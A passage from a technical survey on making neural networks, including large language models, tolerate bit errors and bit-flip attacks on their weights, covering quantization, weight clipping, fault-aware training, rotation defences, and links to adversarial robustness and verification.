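Stutz and colleagues model accidental errors by flipping each stored bit with probability $p$. They model an attacker who knows the weights and gradients and can flip up to $\epsilon$ bits, at most one per weight. This attacker is stronger than a real one, who can flip only the weak cells in a particular memory.

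Their attack adapts projected gradient descent to stored bits. After each step, it keeps only the changes to the $\epsilon$ weights that changed most, and in each of these it flips only the highest bit that changed. A step takes at most 0.2 seconds no matter how many flips the attacker is allowed, so the attack is fast enough to use during training.

### Details of the number format

Quantization choices that hardly affect ordinary accuracy can greatly change how well a network tolerates bit flips. The table gives test error on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights. Each row adds one change to the row above, and random guessing gives 90% error.

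| Quantization | Error without flips | Error with 0.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63% | 90.71% |
| A separate range for each layer | 4.36% | 24.76% |
| Ranges not centred on zero | 4.36% | 40.78% |
| Unsigned integers | 4.42% | 17.00% |
| Rounding to the nearest integer | 4.32% | 11.28% |

Flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by half of the range. If the whole network shares one range, a few large weights in one layer widen it and make flips more damaging in every other layer. Rounding matters even more with 4-bit weights. With 0.05% of the bits flipped, the error was 90% when the software cut off the fraction and 5.75% when it rounded.

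The paper attributes the gain from unsigned integers to the sign bit, which means little when a range is not centred on zero. That explanation seems incomplete, because flipping the top bit moves a weight equally far in both formats.

### Why clipping spreads importance

Weight clipping keeps every weight between $-w_{\max}$ and $w_{\max}$ during training. Suppose a unit has ten inputs, all equal to 1, and must produce a score of 1. Without clipping, training might set one weight to 1 and the other nine to 0. The layer's range then runs from −1 to 1, and flipping the top bit of any of the ten weights lowers the score from 1 to about 0.

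If clipping limits the weights to 0.1, the unit reaches the same score only when all ten inputs have a weight of 0.1. The range now runs from −0.1 to 0.1, so a flip in the top bit of one weight lowers the score by only about 0.1, to 0.9.

Clipping works because training pushes the network towards high confidence, which requires large differences between the final scores. When no single weight can be large, the network has to use many weights to produce those differences. Shrinking the original weights to a tenth of their size would not help, because the score would be 0.1 and a flip would still remove all of it.

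Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks to be less confident. They set the target for the correct class to 0.9 instead of 1, which reduced the need to use many weights. With 1% of the bits flipped, this change raised the error of a clipped network from 13.08% to 29.40%.

Layers differ in the size of their weights, so a single limit may constrain only a few layers. Giving each layer its own limit improved tolerance further. But very tight limits hurt ordinary accuracy. With all weights limited to 0.025, the network could no longer reach high confidence, and its error without bit flips rose to 7.10%.

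### Training with random flips

The next step is to expose the network to bit errors while it learns. For each batch of images, the training software does the following:

1. It clips the weights and quantizes them.
2. It runs the batch with these weights and computes a gradient.
3. It flips each stored bit with probability $p$, runs the same batch again and computes a second gradient.
4. It uses both gradients to update the original weights, which it keeps in floating point without the flips.

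The flips are different each time. They start only after the loss has fallen below a set level, because a network trained with them from the beginning may fail to learn. The second run roughly doubles training computation but adds none when the finished network is used.

The table gives average test error over 50 random patterns of flips, again for CIFAR-10 and 8-bit weights.

| Method | No flips | 1% of bits flipped | 1.5% of bits flipped |
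|---|---|---|---|
| Improved quantization only | 4.32% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| One clipping limit | 4.82% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| A clipping limit for each layer | 4.96% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
| A limit for each layer and random flips | 4.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

Clipping provides most of the benefit, and training with flips adds a smaller gain that grows with the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, the standard deviation between patterns also fell from 6 percentage points to 0.2, so the low average does not seem to hide frequent collapses.

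According to Stutz and colleagues, these methods can save about 20% of memory-access energy with 8-bit weights while losing less than 0.8 points of accuracy, or about 30% with 4-bit weights while losing less than 2 points. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, an earlier version written before the team added separate limits for each layer, reported losses of up to 1 and 2.5 points, respectively. The percentage saved across a whole chip would be smaller.

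The larger saving comes mainly from the lower voltage. At an error rate of 1%, which corresponds to the 30% saving, the best 8-bit network in the table also loses about 2 points compared with an ordinary one. Using 4-bit weights saves more energy because the chip reads half as many bits.

These results cover only bit flips in the weights, but a chip may keep inputs and activations in the same low-voltage memory. In a network trained on weight flips, flipping 0.5% of the input bits raised the error rate to 22.4%, and flipping 0.5% of the activation bits raised it to 19.8%. Training on all three kinds of flips lowered both error rates to about 14% but doubled the error rate without flips to 9.16%. A designer could instead keep inputs and activations in separate memory at a safer voltage, which would complicate the chip.

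Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, argue that training with bit flips takes too much computation for large networks, because the software has to make a random decision for every bit. They instead change the loss function to subtract a fixed margin from the correct class's score, so the network has to score that class further above the others. The loss also compresses all scores into a fixed range, because a fixed margin means little if scores can grow without limit.

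Training that demands a wide lead for the correct class raised the accuracy of one small 4-bit network by 15 points when 1% of the bits were flipped. That gain was relative to the standard loss, however, and clipping may achieve as much. The two methods are closely related, since clipping also depends on such training.

### Training for one particular chip

Before this work, some engineers measured which cells failed on a particular chip and trained the network around them. Stutz and colleagues tested this method by training a network with a fixed pattern that flipped 2.5% of the bits. The network's error was 7.41% with that pattern but 61.59% with random patterns at the same rate. With this method, a manufacturer would therefore have to measure every chip and train a separate network for each one.

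The network may not even work on the same chip at a higher voltage. In a version without clipping, the error rose from 7.87% to 14.14% when the share of flipped bits fell from 2.5% to 1%, although all the remaining flips had been present during training. The network had evidently adapted to the wrong values, so correcting some of them made it less accurate.

Training on random flips carried over much better to real chips. On one chip with 2.75% of its bits wrong, the error was 7.58%, about as good as training for a fixed pattern. On another with 1.08% of its bits wrong, the error was only 7.34%, even though the faults lay in columns and mostly turned 0s into 1s, which the random model does not represent.

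### How well the networks resist an attacker

Adversarial bit-error training uses the worst flips the attack can find instead of random ones, just as adversarial training uses attacked inputs. The table shows the highest error that Stutz and colleagues found in 80 attacks on each CIFAR-10 network. The networks have about 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits.

| Method | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
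|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved quantization only | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Clipping | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Clipping and random flips | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Clipping and adversarial flips | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

Adversarial training had its largest advantage over random training at 320 flips, where it reduced the error from above 90% to 26.22%. Random training did slightly better at 160 and 480 flips, and at 640 flips every network failed on most images.

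The success of training with random bit flips is surprising, because training on random noise generally gives little protection against adversarial inputs. The number of flips probably explains the difference. At a rate of 2%, training flips about 880,000 bits at every step, including 110,000 top bits. This damages far more weights than an attacker could with a few hundred well-chosen flips.

Adversarial training was more useful on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 160 bit flips, the error was 88.81% with clipping alone, 69.90% with random training and 19.44% with the best adversarial version. But adversarial training is hard to tune, and allowing the attack more flips during training did not make the CIFAR-10 network more robust.

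The result also depends on the attack. The progressive bit search described earlier needed an average of 2,253 flips to push the randomly trained network's error above 90%. The newer attack raised the error to 80% with only 640 flips, so testing with the older search alone would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

*LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) provides independent evidence that limiting the range of the weights matters most. During training, it penalizes both factors in the gradient-based estimate of a flip's damage: the size of the weight's gradient and how far flipping the top bit moves the weight. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, the 100 most damaging flips raised the loss by an average of 0.031 each. Penalizing the range reduced this to 0.012, and adding the gradient penalty reduced it to 0.009.

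The gradient penalty was not effective on its own. At a high setting, it cut the number of weights that looked dangerous by about two-thirds, but the worst bit flips did as much damage as before. This resembles the gradient masking seen in some defences against adversarial inputs.

Their other results are less encouraging. Without error correction, ResNet-18 fell to chance accuracy within about 100 chosen bit flips, whether they used their own method or any of four earlier ones. They did not test the training method of Stutz and colleagues, which withstood more flips on the same dataset. They also fine-tuned the networks for only ten epochs, which may have weakened the defences.

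Tolerance and error correction worked better together. Rahaman and Bhunia assumed a code that repairs every flip in the four highest bits of the most sensitive 1% of weights. With this code, an ordinary network scored 17% after 300 flips in unprotected bits, and their fault-tolerant network scored about 94% in each of three training runs. That assumption fails if an attacker can put enough flips into one codeword.

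### Choosing a more tolerant architecture

A network's design also affects how well these methods work. Stutz and colleagues used group normalization, which computes averages from the current activations. With 1% of bits flipped, switching to batch normalization raised a clipped network's error from 8.93% to 18.32%. The same switch raised the error of a more tightly clipped network from 14.84% to 89.48% under 160 flips chosen by progressive bit search.

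The order of layers can matter too. Cavagnero and colleagues trained an image classifier while corrupting its activations with blocks of wrong values like those seen in radiation tests. This training helped little by itself. In the usual design, normalization comes before the activation function, so the huge faulty values distorted the averages that the normalization layers learned.

They therefore put the activation function first and replaced the ReLU with ReLU6, which caps values at 6. With these changes and fault-aware training, the share of faults that changed the predicted class fell from 37.5% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10. The finished network was as fast as the original, but training took 70 minutes instead of 50.

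About as many faults still changed some of the output numbers, but far fewer changed the predicted class. The experiment tested transient errors in activations, so it does not show that the same design would tolerate wrong weights.

### Rotating a trained language model

Retraining a large language model to tolerate bit errors would be expensive. Liu and Chen instead propose Rotated Robustness, a defence that changes how a trained model represents its weights. It addresses the failures they traced in OPT-125M, where faulty weights multiplied an unusually large activation.

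A linear layer multiplies its activations $X$ by its weights $W$. If $Q$ is a rotation, meaning a matrix for which $QQ^\top$ is the identity, then

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^\top W).$$

The layer can therefore use rotated activations and rotated weights and still give the same result, apart from rounding. The simplest step mixes two activations, $a$ and $b$:

$$(a, b) \rightarrow \left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

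This turns the pair (6, 0) into (4.24, 4.24). Each further round doubles the number of positions that share the original value and divides the amount in each by $\sqrt{2}$. After nine rounds, an activation of 6 contributes about 0.27 to each of 512 positions. A weight with a flipped bit then multiplies that 0.27 instead of 6, plus whatever the other activations contribute to the same position.

Mixing takes time, so the software first runs sample text through the model, records the largest value of each activation, and mixes the activations with the highest peaks most thoroughly. After 100 chosen bit flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 when the software assigned mixing by peak value and about 181,000 when it assigned the same amount at random.

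In the random-flip test described earlier, the rotated Qwen2.5-7B had no failures in 1,000 trials, compared with 34 without protection, and its worst perplexity was 8.43. The other three models in this comparison also had no failures after rotation, but they had failed in only one or two trials without it, so their lower worst-case perplexity is better evidence than the failure count.

Liu and Chen then used progressive bit search to attack eight models with up to 14 billion parameters. Without protection, 2 to 18 bit flips were enough to push each model's perplexity above 100. After rotation, OPT-125M lasted for 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B for 99, and the other six models stayed below the threshold for all 100 flips in the test.

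QuaRot, an existing rotation method designed to improve quantization, did just as well on the five largest models and worse on the three smallest. Most of the protection for large models therefore seems to come from rotation in general, and the new method's main advantage for them is speed. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, the new method added 5–14% to prompt processing time, compared with 14–68% for QuaRot. It also added 0.5–10% to the time for generating each word and less than 0.6% to storage.

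An attacker would have to change between 1,906 and 12,197 bits in a rotated model to reproduce the effect of one particular disastrous flip. An attack that chooses different bits can succeed with fewer flips, as when progressive bit search ruined the rotated OPT-125M with 79.

Rotation protects only the 8-bit weights in linear layers. An attacker could still target the scales that many weights share, the normalization parameters or the data that describes the rotation. Rotation also would not help much with floating-point weights. It reduces the activation that multiplies an error, but a weight corrupted to 10³⁸ would ruin the result even when multiplied by 0.27.

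### From small image networks to large models

Stutz and colleagues found that training with random bit flips improved less on clipping for TinyImageNet, a moderately harder image task with 200 classes, than for CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, their adversarially trained network had an error of 37.83% without flips, 61.06% after 160 chosen flips and 97.73% after 240.

Early tests on language models are also discouraging. Rahaman and Bhunia applied their training method to three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Without error correction, ten chosen bit flips raised the perplexity of every model above one million, with or without the training. The training did help when they protected the most sensitive 1% of weights in Llama-3.2-1B, but 100 flips still raised its perplexity from 12.6 to 61, compared with 210 for an ordinary version with the same protection.

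Training with milder noise is practical at a somewhat larger scale. *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, which has about three billion parameters, kept its full-precision performance after such training. The noise prepares the model for quantization errors, which are far smaller than the errors caused by flipped bits. In the CIFAR-10 network, 8-bit quantization errors had less than a thousandth of the weights' power (their average squared size), while the errors from flipping 1% of the bits had more power than the weights.

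The choice of architecture may also help language models tolerate weight errors. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) tested diffusion language models on analog chips, which compute inside the memory and so add noise to the weights. These models withstood 1.4 to 3 times as much noise as the usual models, which generate one word at a time. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) considers models whose weights take only two values, at bit error rates of up to 10%. In these models, a bit flip can only reverse a weight's sign, provided that the separately stored scales remain correct.

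Rotation has the best results on large models so far because it needs no retraining and works on models with billions of parameters. However, the random-flip tests used an error rate of 0.03%, and memory run at the voltage that saves 30% of the energy would have about 33 times as many wrong bits.

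## Whether robustness to inputs carries over to faults

A car's network may already have wrong bits in its weights when it processes an altered image of a stop sign. Most of the tests described so far involve only one of these disturbances, so they don't show whether changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together, or whether training a network to resist altered inputs changes how well it tolerates faults. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that combined changes can be dangerous. Experiments on the effect of training have produced conflicting results, partly because they used very different errors.

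### How two tolerable changes add up

Suppose a single unit has weights (2, −1) and receives the input (0.5, 0.5). Its score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and a positive score means "stop sign". If an attacker can change each input value by 0.1, the worst choice is (0.4, 0.6), which lowers the score to 0.2. If a fault can change each weight by 0.25, the worst result is (1.75, −1.25), which lowers the score to 0.25. The unit still recognises the sign in both cases. When both changes occur together, the score is 1.75 × 0.4 − 1.25 × 0.6 = −0.05, and the unit no longer recognises the sign.

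With $\delta$ for the change in the input $x$ and $\Delta$ for the change in the weights $w$, the new score is

$$(w+\Delta)\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta + \Delta\cdot x + \Delta\cdot\delta.$$

In this example the four terms are 0.5, −0.3, −0.25 and 0. The last term, which contains both changes, happens to be zero, so the total damage is the sum of the separate losses. An engineer could have predicted the failure from those losses, but not from knowing only that the unit passed both tests. Prediction is harder in a deep network, because an input error may grow as it passes through the faulty weights of every layer.

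The formula also shows why robustness to input changes need not bring robustness to weight changes, or the reverse. The largest loss from the input alone is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 3. The largest loss from the weights alone is 0.25 times the sum of the inputs' sizes, which is 1. Training can reduce one of these sums without reducing the other.

### Attacking inputs and weights at once

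Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) believe their *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* is the first study of simultaneous attacks on inputs and weights. They extended PGD so that each of its 100 steps moves every pixel and every weight in the direction that raises the loss, with one limit on changes to pixels and another on changes to weights. Their networks classified MNIST digits and had four layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units. They ran the attack at many combinations of the two limits and summarised each network's accuracy across them in one score.

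A network with adversarial training resisted changed inputs, but it was less accurate under changed weights than a network with ordinary training. A network trained to resist weight changes was only slightly better than the ordinary one against changed inputs. The best results came from adding to adversarial training a penalty that estimates how far weight changes could narrow the gap between the correct class's score and another class's. This raised the overall score by about 24% compared with adversarial training alone. The combination also outperformed a network trained with penalties for both kinds of change but without attacked images.

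The 24% gain covers the whole range of attacks, so it could come mostly from better resistance to weight changes. Tsai and colleagues also report no repeated training runs, and they used different optimizer settings for the ordinary network and the adversarially trained ones. Their results show that a network can resist altered inputs and still be fragile when its weights change, but they are weaker evidence that adversarial training caused the fragility.

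### Weights stuck at zero

In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (August 2026), Manali Dangarikar and Cory Merkel imitated a more realistic kind of fault, memory cells that are permanently stuck. They trained a small MNIST network with three convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights across the whole image, and then set up to 80% of the weights, chosen at random, to zero.

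The adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary ones, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were zero. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the boundary between classes away from the training examples, and that zeroed weights move it back toward them. They say their results fit this explanation but do not prove it.

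The results varied widely between runs. With 40% of the weights at zero, the adversarially trained network averaged 70.4% on unaltered images, with a standard deviation of 31.1 percentage points over five runs. A 95% confidence interval for that average would be roughly ±39 points. The adversarially trained networks also trained for five more epochs than the ordinary ones. The clearest differences appeared at fault rates far above those of working memory, even when it runs at a very low voltage.

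Duddu and Pillai reached the same conclusion with a larger network on CIFAR-10. When they raised the share of parameters stuck at zero from 50% to 90%, an adversarially trained network lost 26.93 points of accuracy and a comparison network lost 1.14. But they had trained the comparison network with L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights and can improve fault tolerance, so the test does not compare adversarial training with ordinary training. Both figures also omit any accuracy lost before half of the parameters were stuck at zero.

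Most of their other evidence is indirect. They estimate fault tolerance from the gap between training and test accuracy, reasoning that a network that overfits relies too heavily on a few weights. The gap was 9.26 points for ordinary training and 17.22 for adversarial training with a limit of 8/255, but with a limit of 2/255 it was 8.19, slightly smaller than for ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, adversarial training widened the gap by less than one point.

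The gap is also a poor substitute for injecting faults, because an inaccurate network can have a small gap. A network that gave every image the same label would have almost none. One of their networks, trained with a method that protects the privacy of the training data, had a gap of only 0.75 points because its accuracy was low on both sets, at about 76%.

*Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (Duddu, Rao and Balas, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a method in which networks compete during training. One extracts features from an image, and another tries to distinguish those features from random samples. The paper first circulated as *Adversarial Fault Tolerant Training for Deep Neural Networks*, but "adversarial" refers to this competition. The method does not use attacked images, so the paper is not evidence on whether robustness to inputs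 carries over to faults. It does show how much regularization matters. With half of the weights stuck at zero, a regularized network scored 84.78% and an unregularized one 54.49%, which is why Duddu and Pillai's choice of comparison network is a problem.

### Flat regions of weight space

Other work, on flat regions of the loss surface, suggests that the two kinds of robustness support each other. In these regions, small changes to a network's weights barely raise the loss.

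Wu, Xia and Wang began with a problem in adversarial training, as they explain in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). After 200 epochs, their CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. As training went on and this difference grew, the region around the weights became steeper. They therefore added a second attack, on the weights, to each training step:

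1. PGD alters the images to raise the loss.
2. The software moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss on those altered images.
3. It computes the gradient at the moved weights and uses it to update the original ones.

If $\rho(w)$ is the loss on attacked images, the goal is

$$\min_w \max_v \rho(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \leq \gamma\|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l,$$

where $v$ is the change to the weights and $\gamma$ limits its size relative to each layer. Adding this step made several existing forms of adversarial training more robust to attacked inputs.

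In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured flatness in many adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by changing the weights, attacking the images again for the changed network and recording how much the loss rose. Networks that resisted attacked inputs better were generally flatter. Weight clipping, which helps networks tolerate bit errors, also improved resistance to attacked inputs. This is the best sign that one training method can help with both problems.

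However, these researchers measured flatness to explain robustness to inputs, and did not test fault tolerance. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes Wu's method, which aims for robustness to inputs, from its own, which aims to withstand weight changes. Stutz and colleagues also found that the relationship between flatness and robustness to inputs was weaker for worst-case weight changes than for random ones. A network trained with Wu's method looked flat in random directions but very steep in the worst ones.

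### A test with random bit errors

In *NeuralFuse*, Sun, Hsiung and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether training with Wu's method helps against bit errors. They flipped random bits in 8-bit weights, as happens in memory at low voltage, and averaged accuracy over ten error patterns.

| Network | No flips | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained without attacks | 92.6% | 70.1% | 38.9% |
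| PreAct ResNet-18, trained with Wu's method | 89.7% | 63.2% | 23.0% |

The benefit of the training did not carry over to random bit errors. The training may not be what made the results worse, though, since the two networks also differ in design. PreAct ResNet-18 puts normalization and the activation function before each convolution, and earlier experiments showed that the order and type of these layers can greatly affect fault tolerance. At the lower error rate, the difference is also small enough that the choice of error patterns could explain it.

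NeuralFuse tested whether altered inputs could compensate for faulty weights. Sun and colleagues trained a small additional network to change each image before it reached the faulty classifier. With 1% of the bits flipped, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 38.9% to 89.0%, although it lowered accuracy without flips to 89.8%. The changes to the images were not held to a limit like the 8/255 that attackers usually observe. With ResNet-50, the same additional network raised accuracy only from 26.1% to 36.1%. Still, the experiment shows that inputs and weight errors can interact strongly, and that a designer can sometimes exploit this.

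### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in which networks they compared and in what they did to the weights.

| Study | Errors in the weights | Networks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Small worst-case changes to every weight | Adversarial and ordinary training | Adversarial training was weaker |
| Dangarikar and Merkel | Up to 80% of weights set to zero | Adversarial and ordinary training | Adversarial training was weaker, mainly above 20% |
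| Duddu and Pillai | 50–90% of parameters set to zero | Adversarial training and L2 regularization | Adversarial training was weaker |
| Stutz and colleagues | Random and worst-case changes, relative to each layer | Different forms of adversarial training | Networks that resisted inputs better were flatter |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.5% or 1% of bits flipped | Wu's method and ordinary training | Wu's method was weaker, but the designs differed |

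Some of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Adversarial training could make a network more fragile than ordinary training does, even though the best forms of adversarial training produce less fragile networks than the worst. The flatness studies also measured the loss on attacked images, whereas fault-tolerance tests mostly use ordinary images. Stutz and colleagues warn that flatness on ordinary images cannot be expected to predict robustness to attacks.

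The scale of the weights matters too. Halving both weights in the earlier example gives (1, −0.5). The score for the same input falls to 0.25, but the sign of the score is unchanged for every input, so the unit makes the same decisions. Changing each weight by 0.25 reduced the score to 0.25 before the halving and reduces it to zero afterward. The unit looks more fragile only because the allowed change did not shrink with the weights.

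Tsai's networks can be rescaled in a similar way, since multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves every output unchanged. Their attack could change each weight by at most a fixed amount, so their result may partly reflect how large each training method made the weights. Stutz and colleagues showed that rescaling also distorts a common measure of how sharply the loss curves. Scaling a network's weights up lowered the measure from 1,990 to 505, and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, although the network's robustness did not change. They and Wu therefore set their limits relative to each layer's weights. Relative limits also better match faults in quantized memory, where the size of a bit flip scales with the range of the weights.

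Even with relative limits, bit errors are much larger than the changes in the flatness studies. In the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, flipping 1% of the bits produced errors whose combined size exceeded 100% of the weights' size. Stutz and colleagues used random changes of up to 50% and worst-case changes of around 0.5%. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* adds that bit errors have an unusual pattern, unlike a small change to every weight. A network can lie in a flat region and still fail when a flipped top bit moves one weight far outside that region.

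These results justify testing every adversarially trained network for fault tolerance, but they do not establish that adversarial training generally harms it. A fair test would use the same architecture, number format and regularization with and without adversarial training. It would flip bits at rates found in real chips and would need far more than five training runs if the results vary as much as Dangarikar and Merkel's did.

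### Hardware noise as a defence

Some engineers have proposed the reverse, that hardware errors can protect a network against adversarial inputs. In *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021) studied memory that combines eight-transistor cells, which keep working at low voltage, with six-transistor cells, which often fail. A designer can store an activation's important bits in the reliable cells and save energy on the rest.

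They simulated this memory at 0.68 volts in a few layers of two image classifiers and attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method. The attacks reduced accuracy less when the memory made errors. But the researchers left the errors out of the gradient calculation, so they prepared the altered images for an error-free network and tested them on a noisy one. They also used only a single-step attack and chose which layers to make noisy by how well those layers resisted the same kind of attack.

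Their measure of robustness is also a problem. They report "adversarial loss", which is accuracy on ordinary images minus accuracy under attack. If noise lowers ordinary accuracy from 90% to 84% and leaves accuracy under attack at 20%, adversarial loss falls from 70 to 64 points, although the network resists attacks no better. In their tests, the noise did lower ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy, by 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on CIFAR-100.

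The paper also tested analog crossbars, grids of adjustable resistors that multiply and add by combining electric currents. Wire resistance and variation between devices make the results slightly wrong. The researchers tried two attacks, one using gradients from the original software network and the other using gradients from a model of the imperfect hardware. Adversarial loss was about 10–20 points lower on the crossbars than in software.

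The PGD attack that used the hardware model did less damage than the one that did not, by more than 4 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 7 on CIFAR-100. Knowing the hardware should never weaken an attack, because the attacker can still use the images made with the software network. The result suggests that the hardware model gave poor gradients. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the protection to gradient obfuscation, another name for gradient masking.

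An adaptive test of such a defence would need to do the following:

1. Include the hardware errors when it computes the gradient. The backward pass can handle bit flips in the same way as rounding.
2. Average the gradient over many error patterns if the errors differ between runs. If the same cells fail every time, the attacker should use that fixed pattern.
3. Take many steps from several starting points, and also try attacks without gradients and images prepared on an error-free copy. An image counts as protected only if all of these fail.
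4. Repeat each test under new errors and report the accuracy under attack, not just the drop in accuracy.

NeuralFuse already averages over random bit errors during training, so the approach is practical. At each step, Sun and colleagues simulated ten faulty copies of the classifier and looked for input changes that helped all of them. They adapted this procedure from a method for attacking randomized systems, and an attacker could use it to find harmful changes instead. Until a noisy memory has withstood such an attack, a designer should treat its errors as a drawback of saving energy, not as a defence.

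### What quantization does to both properties

Integer weights limit the damage from a single bit flip, but using fewer bits does not make a network steadily more tolerant of faults. Sun and colleagues reduced the precision of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and flipped 0.5% of its bits.

| Bits per weight | Accuracy without flips | Accuracy with flips |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.6% | 70.1% |
| 6 | 92.6% | 68.4% |
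| 5 | 92.4% | 52.7% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 84.8% | 11.3% |

The 4-bit network performs almost as well as the 8-bit one until bit errors occur. The size of the flips explains little of the difference that then appears. With the scale Sun and colleagues used, flipping the top bit moves a 4-bit weight only about 13% further than an 8-bit one, and the top bit is equally likely to flip in both. Coarse rounding probably left the network much less tolerant of further errors, because it had not been trained at that precision. The 4-bit networks trained for bit errors, described earlier, lost far less accuracy.

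Researchers have proposed quantizing the image itself to defend against adversarial inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their crossbars with a defence that rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels, spaced 17 steps apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the values are evenly spread, an attacker who may raise each one by 8 steps can push 8 out of every 17 up to the next level. Each of those values rises by 17 steps, so the average rise is still 8 steps.

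Rounding therefore does not reduce an attack's average effect on a linear classifier. It may help more in a deep network, but rounding masks the gradient, so confirming this would require an adaptive attack.

### What pruning does to both properties

Pruning removes weights, usually the smallest ones, to save memory and energy. Studies of its effect on adversarial robustness conflict. Dangarikar and Merkel cite one study where heavy pruning preserved ordinary accuracy but substantially reduced resistance to attacks, and two where removing weights improved resistance. The studies differ in whether they removed single weights or whole groups, and in whether they used adversarial training.

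Dangarikar and Merkel also tested faults in their own experiment. They removed the smallest weights from the whole network, retrained it, and then set some of the remaining weights to zero. The table gives average accuracy and standard deviation over five runs, with PGD limited to changes of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weights pruned | Under PGD, no faults | Unaltered images, 40% faults | Under PGD, 40% faults |
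|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% ± 0.9 | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 92.3% ± 1.5 | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 71.1% ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 91.3% ± 1.3 | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 92.3% ± 1.3 | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 79.0% ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 89.6% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

Without faults, pruning made little difference to accuracy under attack. When faults set 40% of the remaining weights to zero, the moderately pruned networks did best on average, but differences this large could easily arise by chance in five runs. When faults set 80% to zero, every version scored about 12% on unaltered images, close to guessing.

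These results are consistent with the road-scene experiment described earlier, in which removing 99% of the parameters made the remaining ones more sensitive to bit flips. That network lost far more of its spare capacity, and bit flips can do more harm than weights stuck at zero. Designers therefore need to repeat the fault tests after pruning a network, using the kind of error the chip is likely to produce.

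## What can be proved about perturbed inputs and weights

Verification is an attempt to prove that no disturbance in a defined set changes a network's answer. The set might contain every image within 8/255 of a given photograph, or every network that differs from the original by one flipped bit. An engineer who tests a network counts failures only among the altered images or flipped bits tried, so others may still cause a failure.

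If each of an image's 3,072 colour values can move up to eight steps either way, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible altered images, so checking them one by one is impossible. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks designed to be provable, notes that testing known cases guarantees nothing about other perturbations. A correct proof rules out every attack within the set of perturbations it covers, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

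### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two neurons, $a = \text{ReLU}(2x)$ and $b = \text{ReLU}(x)$. Its score is $a - b$, and a positive score means "stop sign". For $x = 0.5$ the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If an attacker can change $x$ by 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

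1. The input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The first neuron doubles it, so $a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. The second neuron leaves it unchanged, so $b$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
4. The lowest possible score is the smallest $a$ minus the largest $b$, which is 0.2. The highest is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

The score stays positive, so the network recognises the sign for every input in the range.

The same method works for weights. If $x$ stays at 0.5 and faults change the weights 2 and 1 by up to 0.25 each, then $a$ lies between 0.875 and 1.125, $b$ between 0.375 and 0.625, and the score between 0.25 and 0.75.

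When the input and the weights both vary, the software has to multiply two ranges. It multiplies their endpoints in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest products. Now $a$ lies between 0.7 and 1.35 and $b$ between 0.3 and 0.75, so the score could be as low as −0.05 and the proof fails.

The network is still safe, because its score is $x$ times the difference between the two weights, and this product is never below 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The interval method could not prove this because it combined a value of $a$ that requires $x = 0.4$ with a value of $b$ that requires $x = 0.6$. A failed proof therefore means "unknown" and does not show that a harmful disturbance exists.

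This error compounds with depth. For positive inputs, the two neurons and the subtraction return $x$, so a stack of such blocks also returns $x$. But each block triples the width of the calculated range. After one block the range is 0.2 to 0.8, and after two it is −0.4 to 1.4, although the true range is still 0.4 to 0.6.

### Tighter bounds and exact methods

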